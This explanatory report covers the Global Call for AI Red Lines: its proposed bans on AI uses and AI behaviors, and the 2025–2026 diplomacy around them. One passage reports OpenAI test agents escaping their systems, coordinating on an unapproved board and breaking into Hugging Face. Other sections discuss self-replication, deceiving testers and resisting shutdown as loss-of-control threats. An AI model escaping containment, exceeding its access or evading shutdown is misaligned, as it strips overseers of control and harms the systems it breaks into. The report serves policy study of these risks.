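# Unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviors: the two kinds of red line in the Global Call for AI Red Lines

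## What does the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask for, and what has come of it?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open appeal to governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on things that nobody may do with artificial intelligence (AI) and things that AI systems themselves may not do. Three organizations started it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI policy; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting.

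The campaign's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations as signatories, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates. By mid-2026, the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines listed more than 300 people and 90 organizations. The signatories include the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu and two pioneers of modern machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. People at companies that a treaty would bind also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Chinese signatories include the AI company Z.ai and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

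The text has four short paragraphs. It warns of engineered pandemics, mass disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment, human rights violations and a loss of "meaningful human control" over advanced systems. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement, but specifies none. Those appear in the campaign website's FAQ, which the organizers have revised since the launch.

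### The two kinds of red line and the campaign's examples

The organizers define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behavior too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Use red lines limit what people, companies or states may do with an AI system. A government that gives an AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons breaks one, however well the AI performs. Behavior red lines limit what the system itself may do, whether or not a person asked for it. The standard example is an AI that copies itself onto other computers without permission.

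As of mid-2026 the campaign listed six prohibitions on uses:

- delegating nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to AI systems (the US and China agreed on this principle in 2024);
- deploying or using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability;
- using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, the rating of citizens by their conduct;
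- deploying AI systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human;
- using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or to draw minors into hidden or manipulative interactions, with a child-rights assessment before any child-facing system goes into service and continuous monitoring afterwards;
- deploying AI systems that persuade better than human experts in order to manipulate large populations at once, for instance around elections.

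And it listed four on behaviors:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) able to disrupt critical infrastructure. At a minimum this covers mass credential theft that a novice could run, attacks on hardened infrastructure that an AI conducts from start to finish, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them;
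- the deployment of AI systems that help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions;
- the development and deployment of AI systems that can copy themselves, or make themselves significantly better, when no human has explicitly authorized it;
- the development of AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control over them, a rule known as the termination principle.

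The campaign offers these as examples of boundaries that could win broad consensus, but it endorses none of them and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. That choice helped to gather a wide coalition, but it also means that the three hundred prominent signatories have agreed only that red lines should exist, not on where any particular line runs.

### Why prohibitions, and why not "extinction"

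The organizers chose prohibitions over other policy instruments, such as licensing, liability and subsidies for safety research, because they regard prohibitions as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Governments that compete over trade, chips and military power still share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders, and a ban on a few extreme outcomes would require less of them than a common regulatory system.

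The organizers cite as precedent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which rival blocs negotiated during the Cold War. They also cite the later Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The biological convention is a weaker precedent because it had no verification measures, and the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons program after signing it. The organizers gave this history as a reason for including verification and enforcement in their own demands.

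The same wish for broad support led the organizers, after some hesitation, to leave out human extinction, which many AI safety researchers regard as the central danger. They judged that most of the heads of state and organizations would have refused to sign a text that mentioned it. The call refers instead to "losing meaningful human control", which the organizers consider the precursor to most of the worst scenarios, including extinction. Early conversations with signatories suggested that policymakers found this phrase more concrete. The omission disappointed some supporters, but the behavior list still covers part of their concern, since a rule against systems that cannot be shut down makes little sense except as protection against the systems themselves.

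### The commitments it builds on

Few of the examples were new in 2025. The oldest global text on unacceptable uses is the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. All 193 member states adopted it. It calls for a prohibition on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act bans several applications and is binding within the Union.

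The behavior lines owe most to a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five rules for AI systems themselves. No system should be able to copy or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help, and copying includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. None should act to unduly increase its own power and influence. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, and none should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to break the other four rules.

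The campaign's list keeps the IDAIS lines on replication, weapons and cyberattacks, drops those on power-seeking and deception, and adds the termination principle, which comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI that a civil society coalition published in 2018. Dropping the deception rule matters because tests for the other lines are unreliable if the system can fool the testers. IDAIS also went further on enforcement than the Call's text does. Its scientists wanted governments to register large training runs, make access to global markets depend on compliance, and put the burden of proof on developers.

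The remaining commitment came from leading developers, who promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless they could mitigate them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks with such thresholds, but each company defines its own, and the organizers objected that nothing stops a developer from setting them too high or not setting them at all. Turning these private thresholds into common ones was a large part of what the organizers wanted from a treaty.

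### The treaty and the timetable

The organizers want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification mechanisms that outsiders can audit, and an independent body set up by the parties to oversee it. Governments would write the prohibitions into national law, license advanced systems, order safety audits, and punish violations. An international technical body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check that systems from any company or country comply.

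They sketched several routes for 2026. A group of willing countries could take the idea to the G7, the G20 and BRICS. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could publish a brief on which lines are technically clear and verifiable. States could endorse a few initial lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July could include an agreed set in its outcome document. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a joint ministerial statement would open them.

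The Call's headline demand is an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but the last step in the organizers' own timetable is, at best, the start of negotiations for a binding treaty. Even if the plan had fully succeeded, the enforceable part would have come in 2027 or later.

### What happened

In its first six months, the campaign held six workshops in five countries and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty. The organizers say the same six risk domains came up independently at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the campaign convened the workshops and people who attend a workshop on red lines tend to favor them.

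One of those meetings was the Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines privately for several hours. The Future Society's record of the meeting, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists seven domains. It combines manipulation and children's safety into one domain and adds two others: autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. Participants proposed red lines that go well beyond the campaign's examples, such as a ban on models that update their own internal parameters in real time, a ban on hidden communication between AI systems, and a rule that no AI may decide a criminal sentence. None of these proposals had full consensus.

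The participants saw several obstacles to setting red lines. AI already helps to build better AI, so any threshold for forbidden self-improvement would look arbitrary. A human who must approve each strike by an autonomous weapon can rubber-stamp it. For loss of control, they thought no universal line was possible without coordination between the US and China. The Future Society reports that they broadly agreed not to wait for an ambitious treaty and preferred smaller steps through procurement rules, model laws and existing coalitions. They also strongly favored compulsory testing by independent third parties before release. These positions amount to a quiet departure from the Call, which had launched three months before the meeting and counted the meeting's host among its organizers.

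When the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "red lines" as one of four priorities in his opening speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He used the term more narrowly than the campaign does, only for limits on use. He said that AI must never strip people of dignity, and that humans must make the high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. He discussed frontier systems, the most advanced models, under the separate heading of safety, where he asked for common baselines and common methods of evaluation.

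On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closer to the Call's position. He told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI and asked for internationally agreed red lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that he also wanted independent verification.

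By the time the General Assembly met later that month, the kind of AI behavior that red lines are meant to prevent was no longer hypothetical. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from the systems where the company was testing them, organized themselves on a message board that nobody had approved, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the Assembly's general debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. On 23 September the Security Council held its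 first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

The United States also objected at that meeting, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Call's organizers had been more hopeful about American policy. They cited the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for an ecosystem of AI evaluations, as a basis for future thresholds. They also counted Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who had voiced support for binding international guardrails, a claim that is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios said.

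Washington has not refused every arrangement, however. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails at their 2026 summit, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents. The American position leaves room for agreements between governments, perhaps including some of the campaign's proposed prohibitions, but not for the independent international body with power over American companies that the organizers want to oversee their treaty.

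Other governments looked for agreements they could reach without a treaty. In November, French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, which on paper brings them close to the termination principle. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that CeSIA, one of the red lines campaign's founders, thinks the text lacks enforcement power.

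### The deadline

No international agreement on AI red lines exists as of 5 December 2026. The clearest evidence is that on 23 November, at the close of a UN summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres was still calling on states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to finish it within a year. Even that target date is almost a year after the Call's.

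The framework would also be a different kind of instrument, made up of shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, transparency and independent oversight. It would include much of the verification and oversight the campaign asks for, but no list of prohibitions. Guterres did ask for prohibitions when he addressed the Security Council the next day, 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called the integration of AI into nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe", insisted that humans alone decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. These are all use red lines. For how AI systems themselves behave, he asked for baselines, evaluation and safeguards.

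The one event left on the calendar that the Athens participants drew up for 2026 is the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which the United States will host.

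## Why separate uses from behaviors, and does the separation hold?

The separation arose because nobody could say what a safe AI system was. In July 2023, Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers did not know how to write a rule prohibiting only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to describe the precursors of such systems (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). Regulators can require a nuclear power station to use an accepted design with known safety properties, but AI has no such design. Companies relied instead on extra training that discourages bad answers. Russell compared the results to nuclear power stations that leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently.

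That left the more modest option of listing some things that no system should ever do and taking any system that does them off the market. Russell's list began with self-replication and breaking into other computers, and also included defaming real people and, possibly, leaking secrets from the training data. He warned that these conditions were necessary for safety but not sufficient, so a system that met them could still be dangerous.

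Russell's testimony listed limits on what people do with AI separately from limits on what AI systems do, before anyone had named the difference. The limits on use are in the part on current problems, where he noted that many researchers support a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and backed a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine. A footnote suggested banning AI from the nuclear launch chain.

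By September, Fortune (2023) described Russell's proposals as red lines, and in December he used the term himself in a statement to a Senate forum. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) also set out the principle that developers should have to show regulators, before release, that a system will not cross the lines, just as the makers of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines already have to show that their products are safe.

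Russell puts the same argument in the title of his essay "Make AI safe or make safe AI?" Companies build a system first and then try to reduce its bad behavior, whereas Russell wants safety in the design from the start, according to Creative Collaboration's *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N* (2025). In a talk, *AI* (2024), he compared the companies' approach to waiting for an alien spaceship to land and then trying to make whatever is inside safe for humanity. He also explained how red lines avoid the problem of defining safety. What counts as safe varies with culture and context, so the border between safe and unsafe behavior is blurred, but some acts are so clearly unsafe that lawmakers can define them without deciding where the border is.

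*Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports that by January 2025 Russell was calling these "behavioral red lines" and crediting them to the dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists. That credit is only partly right, since self-replication and break-ins were already in the Senate testimony eight months before the scientists met in Beijing. Advice on biological weapons, which is one of the examples that fit the category worst, is more likely to have come from the dialogues. It was missing from both of Russell's 2023 lists but was in the 2024 talk, after the Beijing statement had drawn a line on weapons of mass destruction.

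### The four contrasts

The division took its present form in March 2025, when Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council published the Forum's *AI red lines*. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gave a fuller version in September 2025, as the Call launched, on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The case for the separation in these two articles rests on four differences between uses and behaviors: intent, whose conduct the rule limits, the burden of proof, and timing.

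A use red line is aimed at a person with a forbidden purpose, such as an official who wants to watch a whole city. A behavior red line also has to cover harm that nobody wanted. An example published by the World Economic Forum is an AI agent that spies through webcams because that would help it satisfy a legitimate request.

The rules also limit different parties. A use line forbids users and deployers, the parties that put a system to work, to use it for something like producing child sexual abuse material. It doesn't require any change to the system, which may still be able to produce such material. A behavior line requires the system itself to refuse, even when directly instructed, and to resist "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around its safeguards. Because a machine can't be prosecuted, the duty falls in practice on the developer that built it.

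Separating uses from behaviors affects who has to prove what. To punish a breach of a use line, an authority would normally have to show that somebody broke it. For behavior lines, the OECD.AI article puts the burden on the developer. Once policymakers have defined the line precisely enough, developers must show with high confidence that their system will not cross it, and those who cannot must redesign it. The article compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove an extremely low probability of failure before the plant starts, whether or not the operator yet knows how to design a plant that reliable. The comparison is a good argument for setting the standard by what the public needs instead of what the industry finds easy. It is less useful for showing how developers would meet that standard, because nuclear engineers understand their components, and Russell's testimony describes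 current AI models as black boxes.

Use lines and behavior lines also tend to differ in when their rules take effect. Rules on human conduct usually work ex post, by penalizing a breach after it happens, while rules on technology often work ex ante, as conditions that a product must meet before release. The World Economic Forum article predicts that behavior lines will need a mixture, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent. The OECD.AI article puts more weight on prevention, because fines and prison sentences cannot deter behavior that ends in an irreversible loss of human control. But behavior lines match ex ante rules only loosely, since the campaign's child-safety prohibition, which it classes as a use line, also requires an assessment before any child-facing system goes into service.

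### Which behaviors make good red lines

The World Economic Forum article calls for red lines that are clear, obviously unacceptable and universal. A red line is clear if the behavior is well defined and measurable, obviously unacceptable if any violation is a severe harm by common social norms, and universal if it applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times. The article adds that compliance should be hard enough to force better engineering, which a simple filter on a model's outputs would not do.

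They then tested nine candidates and admitted that some failed. A ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and prior knowledge. Defamation law has gray areas and differs between jurisdictions, as does discrimination law, which protects different groups in different places. The proposed ban on physical attacks on humans included a possible exception for authorized military systems, which is hard to reconcile with universality.

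The OECD.AI article suggests that experts clarify a red line by marking one point where a behavior is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the gap. Self-replication suits this method because it involves identifiable actions. The method is much harder to apply to power-seeking. The article tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that gives the system a substantially greater ability to achieve goals in future. An agent that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task is increasing its power in some sense, and the definition seems to cover this agent too.

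The campaign's list leaves out defamation and discrimination but includes help with weapons of mass destruction, the least clearly defined of the catastrophic risks on the World Economic Forum list. The campaign seems to have given more weight to the scale of a possible harm than to how clearly it is defined.

### Cases that fit and cases that do not

The three main sources for the distinction agree on some cases and disagree on many others.

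| Prohibited thing | Global Call for AI Red Lines | OECD.AI article | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch authority | use | not listed | not listed |
| Self-replication | behavior | behavior | behavior |
| Surveillance | use | both | both |
| Impersonation | use | both | behavior |
| Lethal force | use | use | behavior |
| Child sexual abuse material | use | use | not listed |
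| Help with weapons of mass destruction | behavior | behavior | behavior |

Giving an AI system nuclear launch authority is clearly a use, and unprompted self-replication is clearly a behavior, because a rule for users would not prevent something that no user asked for.

Surveillance can be an unacceptable use or an unacceptable behavior. The OECD.AI article would forbid anyone to deploy AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, and would also forbid an AI agent to track the neighbors or monitor the street for a user who wants better home security. Both rules are useful because the first restrains officials and companies and the second restrains an overzealous agent. But the behavior rule is much blunter. Lawmakers can write exceptions into a use ban, such as one for court-approved investigations, but a system that is unable to conduct public surveillance cannot do it for a court either.

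A use line and a behavior line on impersonation address different wrongs. The use line forbids people to direct an AI to mimic a specific person, which enables fraud, while the behavior line forbids the AI to pass itself off as human. The campaign would ban the deployment of systems that pass themselves off as human, but it classifies this ban as a use line.

Help with weapons of mass destruction does not fit the contrast about intent, because a person usually asks for it and may well mean harm. It counts as a behavior only because the rule requires the system to refuse. By the same reasoning, child sexual abuse material should also count as a behavior, since a person asks for it and a system supplies it. The campaign and the OECD.AI article both class it as a use, and neither explains why it treats the two cases differently.

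The campaign's cyber line is also odd because it prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and releasing an agent is something a company or person does. The World Economic Forum list has a more straightforward behavior line, which prohibits AI systems from breaking into computers.

### "Must not do" and "must not be able to"

All four of the campaign's behavior lines are worded as bans on people developing, deploying or releasing certain systems. Any enforceable law would also have to bind developers and deployers, so calling these "behavior" lines is mostly a matter of labeling.

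More importantly, the lines often ban a capability, meaning something a system can do, whether or not it does it. The campaign's FAQ explains behaviors as "what the AI systems can do", and the campaign's lines on cyberattacks and self-replication prohibit systems "capable of" these things. By February 2026, The Future Society was referring to red lines for "use cases, behaviors or capabilities", as if capabilities were a separate category. Some participants at its London meeting proposed that publicly deployed systems "must not be able to" generate child sexual abuse material. This proposal would turn the campaign's clearest rule for users into a rule about what companies may build.

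Whether a red line forbids an action or the ability to perform it determines what counts as a breach. If a system must not copy itself, its developer can leave the ability in place and rely on training, monitoring and restricted access to keep the system from using it. A breach then occurs only when the system copies itself. If the system must not be able to copy itself, it is in breach as soon as it has the ability, even if it refuses every request and never copies itself. The developer would have to remove the ability or never build the system.

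The campaign's red line on self-replication covers systems "capable of" copying themselves "without explicit human authorization". The second phrase barely narrows the line, because a system that can copy itself with permission can generally do so without it, unless an external barrier stops it. Read literally, the line could therefore forbid ordinary and useful skills, such as installing software on a rented server, once a system can apply them to its own files.

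A capability ban has advantages. One successful attempt in a test is enough to prove that a system has an ability, while a promise that it will never use the ability has to hold for every future input, including inputs designed to trick it. For models that anyone can download, the difference between banning an ability and banning its use nearly disappears, because users can remove the guardrails and use whatever abilities the model has. Russell noted in December 2023 that removing them is trivially easy.

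A capability ban can easily come too early. CeSIA's research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, concedes that some red lines could do more harm than good. It notes that OpenAI was afraid to release GPT-2 in 2019, and judges that a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. OpenAI's own safety framework requires a temporary halt instead of a ban. If a model reaches a critical level of cyber-offense capability, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

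The termination principle shows how far a rule can shift between these forms. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) traces it to the "Termination Obligation" in the Universal Guidelines for AI, which required whoever runs a system to switch it off once it is no longer under human control. Russell's 2023 version required providers to build in a shutdown mechanism that demonstrably works, including on any copies, and to activate it when they detect behavior such as self-replication. The campaign's version prohibits developing a system without such a mechanism, so it is a design rule that doesn't refer to any particular behavior.

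### Too broad, or missing the main danger

When the organizers announced the Call on the online forum LessWrong, in *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, readers raised two objections to the list. One reader thought the red lines on self-replication and termination would cover harmless systems that already exist. Evolutionary algorithms, which solve problems by copying and varying candidate solutions, contain entities that replicate, and engineers design some industrial control systems never to turn off.

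A supporter replied that people can stop almost any current system with a few commands or by cutting the power, and that copying inside an evolutionary algorithm is nothing like a smart virus spreading across the internet. This answers the reader's examples, but it relies more on the intended scope of the lines than on their wording. It also doesn't address downloadable models, because no one can cut the power to every copy once thousands of people have them. To solve this problem, Russell proposed in 2023 that every copy of an open-source system should register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down. Without something like that, the termination line could prohibit publishing model weights altogether, which is a much bigger step than its wording suggests.

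The other objection was that the list omits the most important line, a ban on superintelligence. The reader argued that if AI agents surpassed humans as far as humans surpass animals, specific bans on weapons or self-replication might not constrain them. An organizer answered that the campaign also wants to stop the precursors of such a system, which is why its list covers self-improvement.

That answer depends on someone being able to identify the precursors, and Russell had told the Senate that nobody could. The reader objected that AI already helps to build AI, a difficulty that came up again at the London meeting, and suggested drawing the line instead at a measured level of ability in long real-world tasks, such as running a small business.

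CeSIA's agenda offers company thresholds as a starting point. OpenAI's threshold is either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024, in a single year. These thresholds are specific enough to debate, but several months of fivefold acceleration is a late warning. The same agenda says that any useful line must come before a point of no return, which people may pass without realizing it. The reply therefore doesn't answer the superintelligence objection, at least until someone defines an earlier threshold.

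### What the distinction is good for

The distinction is more useful for assigning duties than for sorting harms. Ritchie illustrates this with cars in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Governments regulate how people drive and also require seatbelts in every car, and the combination works better than either alone because each rule falls on the party best able to follow it. Ritchie argues that some harms from AI come from the models themselves, and that only developers can reduce those.

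On this view, surveillance can reasonably appear under both headings. A police force can decide not to watch a city, and a developer can build an agent that does not spy on the neighbors, but neither can do the other's job. The distinction also shows that use lines alone place no duty on the developer of a system that causes harm when nobody has misused it.

It gives much less guidance on how strict that duty should be. A model that knows how to make a pathogen but reliably refuses to explain how would comply with a rule against giving such help and break a rule against being able to give it. Both rules would count as behavior red lines on the campaign's list.

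## Which uses are already banned, and how could a breach be detected?

Among the red lines on AI uses, rival governments have come closest to agreeing on nuclear command, where a breach would probably also be hardest to detect. The United States and China have each published only one short sentence on it, though the campaign describes it as a principle they have already agreed on.

### What the nuclear states have said

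When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they endorsed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). That sentence does not mention AI, but it comes between one on AI safety and one on developing military AI prudently. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has nearly the same words at the end of a paragraph on AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, made the reference to AI explicit by adding "instead of AI" in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

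The Lima statement has no legal force. Each government issued its own summary of a conversation, and the summaries don't define "human control", require reporting or set a penalty. The statement also covers less than the campaign's red line, which would prohibit handing AI "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as launch authority. Those decisions could include judging whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, which the statement doesn't cover.

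France and the United Kingdom have gone further in a statement. They say their long-standing policy is to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which would include the warning stage. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of only this statement and the Lima one, and mentions nothing similar from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

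That resolution, adopted on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear states to publish doctrines under which AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The nine opponents included the United States, France and the United Kingdom, three of the four governments that had already affirmed human control. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted no.

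The resolution also asks governments to publish doctrine and discuss it in UN forums, so a state could vote against it without supporting automated launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime". General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the nuclear resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

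The meetings of 2026 produced no new commitment from a nuclear power. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments held a three-day informal exchange on military AI in Geneva in June, the first under UN auspices. In November, Guterres repeated that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone. *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (Periódico Zócalo, 2026) reports that on 4 December the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of these weapons, but the nuclear powers did not attend.

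### What an inspector would have to see

An inspector checking compliance with the Lima statement would first need to know where to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations a government is hiding, most of which depend on the hidden activity being large. Satellites can pick up the heat of a large data center, customs records can show a surge in chip imports, and electricity use gives a rough measure of how much computing a site does. These methods are meant to find unauthorized training runs and data centers. They would be of little use against unauthorized deployment, because a program that ranks missile warnings, for example, could run on a few servers in a bunker already full of computers.

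The inspector would then need to examine the software that connects a state's sensors to its launch crews. No nuclear state is likely to show that software to a rival, because the rival could use what it learned to blind or deceive the system. The UN resolution allows for this reluctance by asking states to share information voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

Even with full access, the inspector would struggle to tell whether a program was advising or deciding. Suppose it labels a radar track as an attack, with 97 percent confidence, and an officer has four minutes to respond. Formally, the program advises and the officer gives the order, but whether the officer is really deciding depends on what other information is available, whether there is time to use it, and whether anyone in that post has ever overruled the machine. The inspector could not learn any of this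 from the code. The resolution raises the same concern, warning of distorted information, shorter response times and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Lima statement permits all of these as long as a human makes the final choice.

Software can also be changed before inspectors can arrive. Building a missile silo takes months, but an operator could take only seconds to switch off a setting that requires human confirmation. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved code and check it against the installed code on their next visit. A match would show that the code was the same on both days, but not what ran in between or whether a second copy was connected somewhere else.

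A declaration therefore establishes only what a government is willing to say in public. That still has some value, because officers can cite it when somebody proposes more automation. Rivals would learn more from published procedures. If a state described how many people must authenticate an order and let observers watch an exercise, rivals would learn that a human chain of command exists and that crews practice using it, but not whether an automatic mode exists beside it.

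An inspection could confirm that a particular system, on the day it is inspected, cannot send a launch order without a physical act by a person. A mechanical switch between the software and the launcher would be much easier to check than code, so it is probably the better thing to negotiate about. But checking the switch would not rule out a hidden bypass, and the software could still give people bad advice.

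Of the ten methods, whistleblowers and inspections of developers, which include staff interviews, come closest to revealing how a government uses a system. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous channels and regular face-to-face interviews, since a determined government could stop its employees from contacting anyone. Their model is the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and once awarded $83 million in one case. The comparison is optimistic, because a launch officer who talked to foreign inspectors would risk prosecution for espionage. Secrecy and small teams, which the paper lists as ways to evade whistleblowers, are also already normal in nuclear command.

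### Mass surveillance

A ban on mass surveillance is easier to police. Cameras are visible, companies bid for the contracts, and people who learn they are in a database can complain to a regulator or a court. But the broadest ban is not legally binding, and the one that can be enforced covers much less.

UNESCO's Recommendation bans mass surveillance broadly, but states can ignore it without legal consequences. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it prohibits particular practices rather than all mass surveillance. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), these practices include scraping facial images, using biometric data to infer people's political opinions, and identifying people remotely in real time. The paper also reports that about 90 percent of EU prohibitions on AI come with conditions.

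The Act also excludes systems made exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Its ban on scraping the web for faces to build a recognition database can therefore apply to a company but not to a system built only for an intelligence agency. This is a serious gap in a rule against mass surveillance, because intelligence agencies are among the bodies most able to conduct it.

### A supplier that says no

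Where the law exempts national security, the supplier's contract may be the only limit. A $200 million contract between Anthropic and the US Department of War restricted the use of the company's AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift those limits, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits.

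The case for Anthropic's position is that a developer knows where its model is unreliable, and that no treaty yet covers one of the two uses, autonomous weapons. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the talks ended in November 2026 with a plan to develop regulations by 2028 but no firm commitment to restrain the weapons, and that Russian opposition weakened the result.

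The government also has a serious case. A military answers to elected officials and the courts, and a supplier that can veto lawful operations is making decisions that nobody elected it to make. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. The campaign cites the dispute as a sign that red lines are possible but leaves out the government's case. By mid-2026 the campaign was reporting Anthropic's refusal but no settlement.

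A contract can help enforce a use red line because the supplier can refuse a forbidden use before it happens, without waiting for a treaty. But it binds only one customer, who can look for another supplier, which is why the letter from Google and OpenAI staff mattered. Detection is also uncertain. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can look for forbidden requests, but it may see very little if the model runs on a classified network. The restriction would then depend on the customer's word, much as the Lima statement does.

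### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

The study by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed count of existing prohibitions. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and the European Union. They chose places that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier AI developer, such as Japan, Brazil, India, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They recorded each relevant provision separately, binding or not, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

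The study excludes the United States and China. It also excludes defense and national security, including autonomous weapons, because states often keep those rules secret and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Its figures therefore cover only civilian AI, not nuclear command or military contracts.

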